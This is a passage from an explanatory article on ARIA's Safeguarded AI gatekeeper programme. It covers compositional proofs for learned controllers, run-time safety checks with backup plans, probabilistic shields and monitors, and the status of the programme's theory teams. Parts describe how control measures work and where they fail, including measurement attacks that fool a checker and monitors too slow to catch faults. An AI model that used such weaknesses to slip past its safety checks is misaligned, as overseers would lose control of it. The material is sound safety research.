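Even a cleverer prover might not get around this. One of the competition's benchmarks, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, turns logic puzzles into neural networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for its variables satisfies a list of clauses. Manino builds a network with one hidden layer that can produce a forbidden output if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so proving the network safe requires proving that the puzzle has no solution. Most experts expect that some unsolvable puzzles have no short proof of unsolvability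 in any proof system. If they are right, some safe networks have no short proof of safety for any prover to find, however clever, and the checker would also have to read the long proof.

This argument concerns the worst case, and real controllers aren't designed to encode logic puzzles, but trained networks seem to have a similar problem to some degree. A good theorem often has a proof much shorter than a list of all its cases, and AI provers are now very good at finding such proofs. But a trained network may stay within its limits only because thousands of weights happen to balance, and then a proof has to work through the cases. AI might discover tighter bounds that need fewer cases, or ways to train networks that have short proofs. Either would make it possible to verify larger networks, but so far better theorem proving has reduced the human effort per proof much more than it has increased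 the size of the networks that can be verified.

For larger controllers, an alternative in Dalrymple's thesis is to check each action as the controller proposes it, which avoids having to prove anything about the whole network. For larger plants, it helps to divide the system into components. At the speeds Kong and colleagues report, a single proof for a system with 20 state variables would be infeasible, but proofs for ten systems with two variables each would take a few minutes. This works if contracts between the components allow the ten proofs to be combined into a proof about the whole system.

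## Combining proofs about parts into a proof about the whole

A proof about one component has to assume something about its neighbours. For example, the coolant in the cooling loop stays near its target temperature only if the equipment and the controller don't push that temperature too hard, and the team certifying the coolant may never have seen either of them. An assume-guarantee contract is a guarantee about a component's outputs that holds as long as its inputs meet a stated assumption. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated this kind of reasoning in 1985, and it has since become a central tool of model checking.

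ARIA's theory track wanted a version of assume-guarantee reasoning for its own modelling language. Dalrymple's report on the March 2024 workshop already lists such reasoning among the techniques that a good specification language should include. Myers (2025), in *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning*, outlined how this might work. In April 2026, Capucci and Myers published the track's clearest result so far on combining proofs. They start by observing that a contract on a Moore machine has almost the same form as the machine. Composing lenses connects machines, so the same operation should also connect machines that carry contracts.

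### A contract on a Moore machine

A contract adds three conditions to a Moore machine's update u and view v. φ(s) holds if the state s is safe, α(i) holds if the input i meets the assumption, and γ(o) holds if the output o is within the guarantee. The machine satisfies the contract if, for every state and input,

$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)) \qquad\qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s))$$

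The first implication means that an acceptable input takes a safe state to another safe state. The second means that a safe state produces only outputs that satisfy the guarantee. These implications have the same form as u and v. For example, u combines a state and an input into a new state, and the first implication combines a fact about the state and a fact about the input into a fact about the new state.

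The coolant follows the rule x′ = 0.5x + i. Suppose its contract defines deviations of up to 10 degrees as safe and assumes that |i| is at most 5. The largest possible next deviation is then 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10, so the contract holds. Since the coolant's output is x itself, the guarantee is also |x| ≤ 10. The equipment follows y′ = 0.5y + 0.2m. Under its contract, |y| stays at 4 or less if |m| is at most 10, because 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. Each proof needs only one team's model, and neither involves k, the strength of the equipment's effect on the coolant.

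### Connecting certified parts

The wiring needs a check of its own. Let α_in stand for all the parts' assumptions together and γ_in for all their guarantees together. Let α_out and γ_out be the assumption and guarantee wanted for the whole. The wiring fits the contracts if, for all outputs o of the parts and every outside input j,

$$\gamma_{\text{in}}(o) \wedge \alpha_{\text{out}}(j) \Rightarrow \alpha_{\text{in}}\big(w^\sharp(o,j)\big) \qquad\qquad \gamma_{\text{in}}(o) \Rightarrow \gamma_{\text{out}}(w(o))$$

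Whatever the parts send each other, combined with an acceptable outside input, must be an acceptable input for every part. The parts' guarantees must also together imply the guarantee of the whole.

Capucci and Myers call the rule for connecting parts COMP. The premises are above the line and the conclusion is below it, and ⊨ means "satisfies the contract":

$$\frac{\text{part } n \models (\varphi_n,\alpha_n,\gamma_n)\ \text{ for } n = 1,\dots,N \qquad\quad \text{the wiring fits}}{\text{the whole} \models (\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_N,\ \alpha_{\text{out}},\ \gamma_{\text{out}})}$$

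If every part is in a safe state, every part's output is within its guarantee. The wiring check then shows that every part's next input meets its assumption, so every part moves to another safe state.

In the cooling loop, the equipment's input is m = x. The coolant guarantees |x| ≤ 10, which is the bound the equipment assumes. The coolant's input is i = a + ky, where a is the controller's action. The equipment can contribute up to 4k of the 5 that the coolant tolerates, which leaves 5 − 4k for the controller. So if k = 1, COMP certifies the loop for any controller that keeps |a| ≤ 1.

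| k | Largest contribution from the equipment | Limit on the size of a | Long-run growth factor per step with the controller idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| 2.0 | 8.0 | None works | 1.13 |

Suppose better instruments narrow k to between 0.8 and 1.2. The wiring must fit for every value in that range, so the limit on |a| is 0.2, a fifth of what it would be if k were known to be 1. The same limit works if k drifts within the range from one step to the next, because the check covers each step separately. When engineers measure k again, they only have to redo this inequality, not the proofs about the coolant and the equipment.

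With k = 2, both contracts are still true, but the equipment alone can push the coolant by 8, so the contracts don't fit for any limit on |a|. An idle controller should fail this check, because the loop is unstable at that strength. The last column of the table gives the loop's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which deviations eventually grow or shrink at each step.

Contracts can also fail to fit because someone chose them badly. For example, the equipment also satisfies a looser contract, which guarantees |y| ≤ 5 when |m| ≤ 12.5. With that contract and k = 1, the equipment could contribute 5, leaving nothing for the controller. COMP only checks whether the numbers fit, so someone has to find them first.

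### Why the circular argument works

The coolant's guarantee depends on the equipment's, which depends on the coolant's. Circular reasoning like this can fail. For example, two devices might each copy their input to their output instantly, so each satisfies the contract "if my input is 0, my output is 0". If each one's output is wired to the other's input, both can output 1 forever without breaking either contract, because neither input is ever 0. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) makes the general point that a rule for combining contracts may look obvious but doesn't follow directly from the separate contracts, because the implications can be circular.

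Moore machines avoid this because their outputs depend only on their current states. Suppose the loop starts with |x| ≤ 10 and |y| ≤ 4. These states determine the first outputs before any input arrives, so the first outputs satisfy the guarantees. The first inputs therefore meet the assumptions, which makes the second states safe, and so on. The argument is an induction over time rather than a circular one, but it needs safe starting states, which the contracts don't provide.

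The problem is harder for hybrid systems. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud distinguish a weak and a stronger way of satisfying a contract in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024). A system weakly satisfies a contract if its guarantee holds for as long as the assumption has held. They prove that this is enough when systems are connected in a chain, but that feedback requires the stronger form. A Moore machine automatically satisfies more than the weak form, because if its inputs have been acceptable so far, its next state is also safe.

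### Transferring a certificate from a simpler model

The other main rule, SUBST, uses a map from a detailed machine to a simple one, with σ for states, f for outputs and f♯ for inputs. If the simple machine satisfies a contract, marked here with bars, the detailed one satisfies the translated contract:

$$\frac{(\sigma, f, f^\sharp):\ \text{detailed} \to \text{simple} \qquad\quad \text{simple} \models (\bar\varphi,\bar\alpha,\bar\gamma)}{\text{detailed} \models (\bar\varphi \circ \sigma,\ \bar\alpha \circ f^\sharp,\ \bar\gamma \circ f)}$$

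The circles mean "translate first, then apply the condition". A detailed state therefore counts as safe if its simplified version is safe.

With k = 1, the cooling loop maps to a simpler machine with one variable, z = x + √5·y, which updates as z′ ≈ 0.947z + a. If |a| is at most 0.5, this machine keeps |z| at 10 or less, because 9.47 + 0.5 is less than 10. By SUBST, |x + √5·y| then stays at 10 or less in the full loop, and the proof involves one variable instead of two.

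SUBST also turns a contract into a statement about how a machine behaves over time. A map from a clock picks out one run of the machine, and applying SUBST to that map gives the statement that if the state is safe at one tick and the input is acceptable, then the state is safe at the next tick.

### What remains to be shown about a network

A learned controller π is one more lens, so the wiring check applies to it too. In the loop with k = 1, the check requires that

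$$|x| \le 10 \ \text{ and } \ |y| \le 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |\pi(x,y)| \le 1$$

Nothing else about the network matters to this proof, including how many weights it has, how developers trained it, or what it might be "trying" to do. But COMP doesn't show that the network meets the condition, so somebody has to prove that from the weights, for example by bound propagation over one rectangle of inputs. This is much easier than proving something about the loop directly, because it involves a single decision rather than a sequence of steps. Using SUBST to replace the network with a simpler model also requires first proving that the two match.

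The alternative is to enforce the condition with a limiter, a line of code that restricts every action to between −1 and 1. The contract then holds for every network, including a malicious one. The contract for the loop depends on the limiter, so the verifier doesn't have to examine the network.

This takes little work but is crude. The controller that returns −0.5x is a good one, since it leaves the next coolant deviation at ky, which is at most 4 degrees with k = 1. But at x = 10 it returns −5, which breaks the limit of 1. It fails the contract even though its action pushes in the right direction, because the contract limits only the action's size.

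Capucci and Myers allow a more flexible contract, in which the assumption about the input may depend on the current output. They need this for SUBST, because translating an assumption can introduce such a dependence, but it also helps here. Let the coolant assume that |0.5x + i| ≤ 10 instead of |i| ≤ 5. The condition on the controller becomes

$$|0.5x + ky + \pi(x,y)| \le 10 \quad \text{whenever } |x| \le 10 \text{ and } |y| \le 4$$

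The controller −0.5x satisfies this even for k = 2, because |ky| is then at most 8, but an idle controller doesn't, since 5 + 8 = 13. So a contract can certify a controller that stabilises an unstable loop, provided the contract relates the controller's actions to its observations.

The more revealing contract makes the parts less separate, because the number 0.5, which describes the coolant's inner workings, now appears in the condition on the controller. If the coolant team changes its pump and the number becomes 0.6, the old proof about the network no longer applies. With the simpler contract, the coolant team could make some changes without telling anyone. Real designs will probably need some of the more revealing contracts, because requiring only that a controller's actions be small doesn't ensure that it will stabilize an unstable plant.

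Composition also divides the physical system more easily than the neural network that controls it. If one central network reads 400 sensors, the verifier must still bound a network with 400 inputs even after the grid is split into 50 components.

### Networks that observe

A contract is harder to enforce for a network that estimates the distance to the car in front. The contract should require the estimate to be close to the true distance, but no limiter can enforce that, because it depends on the road as well as the network's output. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that contracts are not enough if the interfaces between components don't preserve the meaning that the contracts rely on. If the network measures the distance to the car's shadow, the braking system can satisfy its own contract and still brake too late.

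*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows a way to avoid part of this problem. Its tool combines contracts without category theory, and its main example is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera relies on machine learning and has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser readings are both within a given error, the median is too, whatever the camera's reading.

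This argument covers 35% of the driving conditions in the example, where a proof in Lean replaces testing. The tool spends its whole simulation budget on the other 65%. After eight hours, it established that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system as one unit for eight hours gave a bound of 91.55%, which the tool beat in 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in the wind, the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%.

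These bounds are far from Dalrymple's example of 1 in 10,000, and better simulation alone wouldn't be enough to reach it. The braking example assumes that full braking slows the car as expected with a probability of at least 99%, so the bound for the whole car can't exceed 99%. Vin and colleagues add up the probabilities of failure when they connect parts, so ten parts would each need a bound of 1 in 100,000 to give 1 in 10,000 for the whole. The results also apply only to the simulated car and drone, and the tool's designers leave the difference between simulation and reality to later work.

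### Lyapunov functions and slack

The contracts so far set hard limits. They can show that a deviation never exceeds 10 degrees, but not whether it dies away. For systems described by differential equations, Capucci and Myers replace the yes-or-no conditions with numerical measures. φ becomes a Lyapunov function, α measures the size of a disturbance, and γ measures the size of an output. This lets them certify input-to-state stability, which means that small disturbances cause only small deviations, and that the deviations fade once the disturbance stops.

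In a continuous-time version of the cooling loop, each deviation shrinks at a rate of half its size, apart from whatever the inputs add. A natural candidate for the whole loop is V = |x| + c|y|, where c is a weight that the engineer picks. (The paper requires smoother functions than absolute values, but these keep the arithmetic simple.) Then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \;\le\; -0.5\,V + |a| + \big(k|y| + 0.2c\,|x|\big)$$

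The bracket contains what the coolant and the equipment do to each other. If c = √(5k), it equals √(0.2k) times V.

Capucci and Myers call this allowance the slack of the wiring. Formally it is a function κ, and the wiring check becomes

$$\alpha_{\text{out}}(j) + \kappa\big(\gamma_{\text{in}}(o)\big) \;\ge\; \alpha_{\text{in}}\big(w^\sharp(o,j)\big)$$

The disturbance reaching the parts may exceed the outside disturbance, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the parts' outputs. The parts' natural decay must offset that amount. In the cooling loop, the decay rate is 0.5. With k = 1, the wiring uses 0.447 and leaves 0.053, so V shrinks slowly when the controller is idle. If the controller keeps |a| at 1 or less, V eventually settles at about 19 or below. With k = 1.25, the wiring uses the entire 0.5, and with k = 2 it would need 0.63. In both cases no decay is left, so the certificate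 no longer shows stability. More generally, the remaining decay must grow without limit as φ grows.

Parts connected in a chain are easier to handle than parts connected in a loop. If the coolant affected the equipment but received no heat back, the engineer could make c tiny, and the connection would use up almost none of the decay. With feedback, a smaller c gives more weight to the heat coming back, which limits how much of the decay the engineer can preserve.

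When wiring diagrams are nested, their slacks add up, so engineers can track how much margin each layer of feedback has used. This seems the most practical idea in the paper. But the calculation above can overstate the margin used, because it ignores signs. Suppose k = −2, because a fan cools the coolant harder as the equipment warms. The loop is stable, since the feedback opposes the deviation, but the calculation gives the same 0.63 as for k = 2 and the certificate fails.

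The Lyapunov version also falls outside the paper's general construction, which produces the yes-or-no contracts by composing lenses in a category of sets that carry conditions. Slack doesn't fit into a construction of that kind, so Capucci and Myers build the quantitative version separately.

### How much the categorical form adds

For ordinary Moore machines, the categorical form doesn't let engineers prove anything new. Researchers have studied assume-guarantee reasoning for these machines since at least 1994, and the proof of COMP takes a few sentences. Methods without category theory also handle several practical problems better.

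One task is finding contracts that fit together. In the cooling loop, let X and Y be the limits on the two deviations and A the limit on the controller's action. The contracts fit if 0.2X ≤ 0.5Y and kY + A ≤ 0.5X. If k is known, a computer can solve these inequalities immediately. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) sets up contracts with adjustable limits like these for whole networks. *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) adds a score for how far a set of contracts is from fitting together, and a search can then reduce that score.

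Software engineers have similar difficulty finding φ itself. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) split a protocol into components and look for a condition on each component that every step preserves under that component's contract. Joining these conditions with "and" gives a condition that the whole protocol preserves, just as COMP joins the φs. With some human help, their method found the condition for an industrial protocol that runs at the database company MongoDB and that no existing automatic technique could handle.

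Another approach divides the task into stages rather than the system into parts. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained networks to steer an agent through nine rooms without touching the walls, despite random noise. An earlier method that trained one network for the whole journey produced no guarantee. They trained a network for each stage, with a supermartingale certificate that holds from anywhere in the region where the previous stage ends. The three stages on the best route were guaranteed to succeed with probabilities of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these gives a guarantee of only about 33% for the whole route, because weak guarantees shrink quickly when stages are chained.

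The categorical form does help a programme that wants to combine many kinds of model. The general construction gives COMP and SUBST for a whole family of systems, so a designer who defines a new kind of machine has to check a list of conditions instead of proving both rules again. Engineers who reuse a wiring diagram with different parts can also reuse its check, as long as the new parts satisfy the same contracts. Because the two rules belong to one structure, a team can certify a simplified model of its component, transfer the certificate to the detailed model, and connect that model to the rest of the plant.

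These advantages are so far theoretical, as Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work, along with a fuller treatment of partially observable Markov decision processes. They also want to use supermartingale certificates to handle richer requirements over time than "always stay in a safe state", such as that every alarm eventually gets a response.

That last extension matters most for a gatekeeper because its specification usually bounds a probability. The simplest yes-or-no contract for a random machine requires every possible next state to be safe. If the noise in the coolant follows a normal distribution, any temperature is possible at the next step, however unlikely, so the contract fails for any finite limit on |x|. Capucci and Myers believe their theory can extend to supermartingales, but they haven't yet published a rule that combines ten small probabilities of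 harm into one.

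## Checking a policy before deployment or each action as it is proposed

The verifier can run alongside the controller and check each action just before it takes effect, instead of certifying the whole policy in advance. Dalrymple expects this to help most when proving every case in advance would take exponential computation. Each check covers only the current state and one proposed action, so the network that proposed the action can be any size.

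The check has to establish that the system can still be kept safe after the action, not just that the next state is safe. A car doing 100 miles an hour towards a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it may already be too late to brake. Dalrymple therefore wants a backup policy that takes over whenever the main policy fails its check. The backup performs worse than the main policy but satisfies the specification in more situations.

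### Always holding a safe plan

The design that Dalrymple cites for this is the black-box simplex. In the older Simplex design, engineers prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop that requirement, so the backup can be another neural network and can even be wrong. Their system always stores a plan, which is a list of actions whose last action repeats forever. A plan is permanently safe if it keeps the system within its limits at every future step, whatever disturbances the model allows. Each step then goes as follows:

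1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this action and then tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The checker works out where the plan leads in the world model. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan.
4. The system carries out the first action of the stored plan and moves on to the rest.

If the check fails or runs out of time, the system keeps the old plan and carries out its next action. The main controller gets control back as soon as one of its proposals passes.

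The safety proof is an induction over steps. The system must start with a permanently safe plan. Suppose it has one at a given step. The checker can only replace that plan with another permanently safe plan, so the next action comes from a permanently safe plan either way. The original check covered every state the action could lead to, so the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. The system therefore has a permanently safe plan at the next step, and at every step after that.

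This argument assumes that the model is right and the checker is correct, but nothing about either controller. It would also hold for a checker that rejected everything, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, that the main controller always stays in control if it proposes only recoverable actions and the backup and the checker are as good as they can be.

### One action in the cooling loop

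In the cooling loop with k = 1, suppose the coolant is 6 degrees too warm and the equipment 2 degrees too warm. The limits are 10 and 4 degrees, and the backup is to do nothing (a = 0). Doing nothing is permanently safe from any state within the limits, because the contracts already certify the loop for any action between −1 and 1. The checker therefore only has to confirm that the proposed action leads to a state within the limits:

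$$x' = 0.5\cdot 6 + 2 + a = 5 + a \qquad\qquad y' = 0.2\cdot 6 + 0.5\cdot 2 = 2.2$$

Any action a between −15 and 5 passes. An action of −5 would bring the coolant to its target in one step. An action of 8 would take it to 13 degrees, so the system does nothing instead and the coolant goes to 5.

The simple contract's range of −1 to 1 is much narrower because it has to work in every state, including one where the coolant is at 10 degrees, the equipment is at 4, and doing nothing already leads to 9. The more revealing contract, which relates the action to the observations, allows the same range as the run-time check. But it requires a proof that the network stays within that range in every state, whereas the run-time check needs only one addition and one comparison per step.

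Engineers can also give each component its own gate. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from its assume-guarantee contract, so that the contracts hold even though the main controllers are uncertified.

### What the freedom costs

A run-time check has to finish before the action is due. Mehmood and colleagues tested their design on simulated F-16s that fly towards each other across a circle, with neural networks for collision avoidance as the backup. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. With the run-time check, which required a separation of at least 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft, a system with 240 state variables, also crossed safely with the check. Kong and colleagues needed 32 hours to prove a certificate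 for five aircraft.

The comparison slightly favours the run-time check, because the aircraft model had no disturbances and the checker had to simulate only one future for each plan. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds, so a laptop that simulated the fifteen aircraft one after another could simulate only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. When Mehmood and colleagues added disturbances to a simpler model of seven robots, computing all the reachable states took about 2 milliseconds.

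The checker also needs accurate measurements of the current state. If the sensors in the cooling loop can be wrong by up to 1 degree for the coolant and 0.5 for the equipment, the checker has to allow for every state in that range. This slightly narrows the range of permitted actions, from between −15 and 5 to between −14 and 4. An attacker can cause a more serious problem. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned control of mobile networks, constructs two different courses of events that produce identical measurements, so a checker that relies on those measurements can't distinguish between them, however fast it is.

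A poor backup makes the gate too strict, since the checker rejects anything the backup couldn't rescue. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that has to get down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through it. The backup is to hide in a side pocket. One filter adjusts each action to keep the backup available. It left the main controller's action unchanged 28.8% of the time. Another checks whether the robot could switch to the backup one step from now, and it kept the main controller in charge 55.3% of the time. The robot stayed safe with both filters but never reached its goal. A third filter, called "gatekeeper" but separate from ARIA's proposal, searches up to ten seconds ahead for the latest moment when switching would still work. It kept the main controller in charge 87.5% of the time, and the robot got through.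 The search took about 11 milliseconds on average, or 1.3 when run in parallel.

### Results on real machines

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a method that does part of the checking before deployment and the rest at run time. The test used a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Before deployment, the designers compute the states from which simple backup controllers can recover, which took about 100 minutes per controller. At run time, the checker predicts where the main controller is taking the robot and looks up whether a backup could recover from there.

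In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the designers made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. Predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. They then injected faults on the real robot.

| Steps predicted ahead | Times the backup took over | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
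|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof was the same in every row. The one-step version failed because the real robot has delays and wheel slip that the equations leave out, and the designers found a large enough margin by trying several. So the real robot's safety depends on the tests as much as on the proof. Seventy takeovers without a violation are encouraging, but even if they were independent, they couldn't rule out a failure rate of about 4%.

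The designers also trained a neural network to imitate a human operator and let it drive the robot. In three runs on an urban track, with a 12-step prediction, it needed about one brief takeover per run and never strayed more than 0.41 metres. Over 81,749 decisions, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50 milliseconds the robot had for each decision.

Takeovers by the backup controller reduce performance. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), they kept a controller trained by reinforcement learning within 0.9 metres of its path but lowered its average speed, partly because the backup had to stay in charge for at least 12.45 seconds after each takeover.

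Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* that certifying the main controller is often the wrong goal, because the most useful behaviour can lie at the edge of what a machine can do, where models are least reliable. They certify only a recovery mode, by proving that it returns the machine to a reference path from anywhere inside a surrounding "tube" of states, at a known rate and despite some error in the model. In tests on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, the recovery mode repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive racing line at the limits of its grip. This is a strong argument for run-time gates on fast machines, although the main controller has to hand over before the car leaves the tube.

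A related filter, which corrects dangerous commands, flew on a modified F-16 in September 2024. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), it passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots tried to break its limits.

### Tasks without a safe backup

Mehmood and colleagues' examples of permanently safe plans are a car that pulls over and stops, a drone that lands, and aircraft that fly in separate circles until a human steps in. The aircraft will eventually run out of fuel, so their plan counts as permanently safe only if the model leaves fuel out.

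If an electricity grid's controller stops acting, supply soon drifts away from demand, so the backup has to be another controller that can balance the grid. Today's grid software might serve as the backup. But then the AI must keep the grid in states that the old software can handle, and much of the economic benefit might come from running the grid closer to its limits than that software can manage.

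For some tasks there may be no adequate backup. A spacecraft in the last seconds of a landing may be too low to abort. A surgical robot halfway through a cut can't safely stop, and unless a surgeon is ready to take over, the only controller able to finish may be the one that just failed its check. If an AI system publishes dangerous information, no later action can recall it, so the checker has to detect the harm in the action itself. The induction also has no base case if the machine is already in a state that no backup can recover from when the gate is switched on.

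Unbounded random noise defeats permanently safe plans just as it defeats yes-or-no contracts. The gate then has to ration risk.

### Shields that allow a little risk

A shield blocks actions that are too dangerous according to the world model. Dalrymple would also use shields during training, so that the controller doesn't waste time exploring actions the verifier would reject. A common kind of probabilistic shield blocks an action if it is too much riskier than the safest one available. But risks add up over successive actions, so two actions that each carry a 6% chance of harm can both pass the shield and together exceed a 10% limit on total risk.

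Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some safe policies. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a robot starts in room A or room B, and the specification allows harm in at most half of all runs. In each room, the robot can act safely or take an action that is certain to cause harm. A policy that causes harm only in room A meets the specification, and so does one that causes harm only in room B. If the shield allows the harmful action in both rooms, a policy that takes it in both will cause harm every time. If the shield blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that meets the specification.

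A proof about the whole policy has an advantage here because it covers what the controller would do in both rooms, while the shield observes only the room the robot is in. A shield can stay safe by assuming the worst about the other room, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments this allowed no more than a classical shield, which tries to block every avoidable risk. They also build shields that start strict and permit more as they process records of past decisions, without ever breaking the limit.

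All these shields require the model's probabilities. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them while the controller is still learning, so their method has to balance safety against the exploration that improves the estimates.

### Noticing that the model no longer fits

A monitor can compare incoming data with the model's predictions and raise an alarm when the two differ. Dalrymple wanted this even for controllers with a full certificate, and Ammann kept it in 2026 as "defense-in-depth".

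The certificate for the machine with the fault count assumes that the count rises with a probability of at most 0.2 at each step. If the true probability were 0.4, harm from a starting count of 3 would be about 700 times as likely as the certificate allows. To watch for this, a monitor can keep a score that starts at 1, doubles whenever the count rises, and drops by a quarter whenever the count falls. If the true probability is 0.2, the expected score stays the same, because 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. If it is lower, the expected score falls. In either case, by the same reasoning as for the certificate, the score has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, so a monitor that raises the alarm at 1,000 will rarely raise a false alarm.

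If the true probability is 0.4, the alarm comes after about 70 steps on average, or roughly five episodes. If it is 0.3, harm is still about 40 times as likely as it should be, but even a monitor tuned for 0.3 needs about 250 steps, or more than 30 episodes. A count of 3 can reach 10 in seven steps, but seven rises in a row take the first monitor's score only from 1 to 128, so the machine can fail before there is enough evidence for an alarm.

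*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a statistical test of this kind. It points out that testing a single learned model is uninformative, because the model is almost certainly slightly wrong, so the alarm should nearly always sound. Testing a range of models, like the range of probabilities the certificate covers, is more useful. Some earlier monitors estimate every transition probability separately, which can be especially slow when a system rarely returns to the same state.

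Limiting false alarms also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect real failures, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes about one method for robots. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a monitor can't detect a change in something nobody measures, or a rare event that hasn't happened yet. It can also fail because of stale data, badly chosen thresholds, or more alerts than people can handle. The paper recommends that designers give every monitored condition a required response and a deadline, since an alarm is useless once it is too late to intervene safely.

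When an alarm indicates that an assumption in the world model may be false, the system can switch to a backup. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses that run-time assurance needs a backup and a rule for switching to it, as well as an alarm. However, the checker approved the backup's plan using the same model, so the backup is dependable only if its proof still holds when that assumption is false.

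## What the programme has built and tried

By late 2026 most of the parts of a gatekeeper existed in some form, but they had mostly not been combined. Neither Ammann's thesis of May 2026 nor ARIA's programme page in late November reports a demonstration that combines a categorical world model, a learned controller and a checked certificate. Kong and colleagues' tilt-rotor aircraft has a learned controller and a certificate, but its model does not use category theory.

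| Part of a gatekeeper | Furthest stage | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Joining models of different kinds | Theorem | DOTS, for three families of system |
| Mixing probability with Knightian uncertainty | Prototype | Liell-Cock and Staton's language, for finite choices |
| Writing models | Deployed tool | Petrinaut, an editor for Petri nets, and CatColab, a more general modelling tool |
| Agreeing on a specification | Theorem | Voting rules with vetoes for minorities, which Dong and colleagues tried on existing datasets |
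| Storing models together with their proofs | Plan | A list of requirements in the 2026 thesis |
| Finding certificates for learned controllers | Prototype | Tools that cope with small networks and a few state variables |
| Checking certificates | Prototype | A verified checker for one solver's proofs, but none for probabilistic proofs as of 2025 |
| Combining proofs about parts | Theorem | COMP and SUBST, which don't yet cover small probabilities of harm |
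| Checking actions at run time | Trials on real machines | Backup controllers and filters on a delivery robot, a racing car and an F-16 |

### Twenty-two theory teams

ARIA funded 22 theory teams in 2024, and their plans went well beyond DOTS. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) reproduces several of them. Ohad Kammar's group in Edinburgh planned a calculus for random processes. Amar Hadzihasanovic's group in Tallinn planned Petri nets that can change mode, so that different places and events become available. The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a non-profit company, planned a programming language for constructions from category theory that existing languages can't express.

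Some of these plans were rival candidates for the foundation. Kammar's team, for instance, left open whether its calculus would contain other formalisms or be contained in one of them.

Baez reported the narrowing in November 2025, while 60 people from the programme were meeting in Edinburgh. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, the main project kept DOTS, the "categorical core" (software for programming with categories) and some example applications, including Jade Master's coloured Petri nets. Baez believed Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others would build the core. All but a few teams could now work on whatever they wanted. Baez was watching from outside and apologised in advance for any errors.

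ARIA's list of theory teams marks seven projects as closed, including Kammar's and Vanessa Kosoy's, and fifteen as active. Fifteen is far more than the "few" that Baez described, so "active" presumably means that a contract is still running. According to MATS's *Sophie Libkind*, DOTS's two main authors, Libkind and Myers, jointly lead the theory track, so the programme seems committed to DOTS in any case.

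Myers, Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others were due to finish a 300-page account of the whole framework by September 2026. This is presumably the "dissertation-length" definition of the languages for models, specifications, controllers and certificates that ARIA had always wanted from the theory track. It's unclear whether it has come out. ARIA's programme page had not announced it by late November, so it may be late, or it may have been released elsewhere. A delay would matter most to the people writing the software, who need one fixed definition to implement and would otherwise have to work from separate papers.

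Baez has mixed feelings about the project, even though his mathematics for joining epidemic models helped inspire DOTS. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* he agreed that category theorists probably do less harm by making AI safe than by making it more powerful. But they could also stay out of AI, and he worried that mathematics this flexible gets used in ways its inventors never chose. Capucci replied that nobody working at this level of abstraction can rule out harmful uses, so the best they can do is encourage good ones. Neither argument is about whether a gatekeeper would work, and Baez wrote that he had no idea how successful the programme would be.

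### Software for models and proofs

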